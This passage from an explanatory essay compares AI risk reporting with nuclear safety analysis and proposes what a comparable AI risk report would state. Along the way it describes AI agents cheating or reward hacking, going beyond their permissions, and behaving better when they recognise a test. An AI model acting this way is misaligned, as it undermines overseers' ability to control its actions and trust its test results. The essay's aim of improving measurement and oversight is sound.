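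European rules already require developers to produce some of this information. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. A developer that signs the chapter must write a safety framework and, before releasing a model in the EU, send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards.

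The developer also has to define measurable risk tiers, based at least on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. But each developer chooses its own tiers and can express a risk estimate as a word, a matrix or a probability. One company could report a "moderate" risk and another a 1 to 5 percent chance of a stated loss, and both would follow the code. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the AI Office may be able to make comparisons that outside readers cannot.

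*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, notes that companies' own frameworks have also served as a foundation for California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act. Building on them makes disclosure more common, but legislators who rely on each company's definitions also carry over the differences between them.

### Where the analogy fails

In a reactor, the exact temperature limit often matters little, because runaway oxidation takes the core past all the plausible limits within minutes. No similar process separates cheating from acceptable shortcuts. An agent that deletes a file to free up space may have done its job or destroyed a colleague's work, depending on whether anyone else needed the file. A range as wide as METR's 24-fold one can result when many cases are borderline.

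Nuclear release definitions have the same weakness, however, and analysts manage it by listing the size, timing and frequency of each release category. AI testers could publish counts for each kind of misconduct, so that readers could apply their own threshold. The threshold for automated research may also be an exception. If AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating, and a company might meet several definitions in quick succession. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Nobody yet knows whether a company would meet the definitions weeks or years apart.

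AI developers also lack accident data to calibrate their risk figures on. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents reported by users, of which an AI classifier rated 121 severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs were uneventful, so they can't be turned into a rate. Attempts to calculate reactor accident frequencies after Fukushima at least had an agreed number of reactor-years to divide by.

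Core damage is rare, so PRA analysts estimate its frequency from more common events such as pump failures. Test runs could provide similar data for AI, but establishing a low rate takes many runs. If a model never misbehaves in *n* independent runs, the 95 percent upper limit on its rate of misbehavior is about 3 ÷ *n*. With 125 clean runs, that limit is 2.4 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean runs, and they would need to resemble real use.

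The hardest problem is that an AI model may behave better when it recognizes a test, whereas fuel rods heat up the same way whether or not someone measures them. Training may also change how much a model reveals. More runs do not help, because every run could have the same bias. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, check whether misbehavior is rarer in runs where the model writes that it is being tested, and compare the results with monitoring of real use. These steps can reveal a bias but cannot prove that none remains, since a model might recognize a test without writing that it has.

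Even so, an imperfect test can support a limited comparison if everyone knows how the testers ran it. Regulators already use PRA results this way, alongside other evidence.

### What a comparable AI risk report would state

OpenAI, in its guidance on outside evaluations, describes a comparison as a test of how different models perform under equivalent conditions. It expects evaluators to explain how they checked for problems such as reward hacking and refusals that could make a result invalid. A report that lets readers judge whether two developers' conditions were equivalent would need to state:

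- the event, with examples of borderline cases that the testers counted and cases that they did not;
- who or what detected the event, and how many known cases that method missed;
- the exact version of the model, the software and tools around it, and whether it worked alone or with other agents;
- the kinds of task, how the testers chose them, and how common each kind is in real use;
- the number of runs and the result for each kind of task, as well as the average;
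- the rate before and after safeguards, with each safeguard named;
- how often the model mentioned that it might be in a test, and the rate with and without those runs;
- whether training had acted on the behavior or the written reasoning that the testers used as a proxy;
- who ran the test, who paid, who could edit the report, and what they removed;
- for a threshold, its exact wording and date, the baseline, and whether the judgment covers one model or the whole company.

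The main numbers fit in a few sentences, as in this invented entry. In 2,000 runs over 40 kinds of task, a model went beyond its permissions 36 times, or 1.8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 1.3 to 2.5 percent if the runs were independent. A monitor stopped 30 of the 36, leaving six, or 0.3 percent of all runs, after safeguards. In 500 runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test. It went beyond its permissions in two of those runs, or 0.4 percent, compared with 34 of the other 1,500, or 2.3 percent.

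If another developer used the same tasks and definitions and reported 0.3 percent, a reader could tell whether to compare that figure with 1.8 percent or with 0.3 percent. With only a headline rate, the reader could not tell, and one developer could appear six times as safe as the other simply because its rate included the effect of its monitor.
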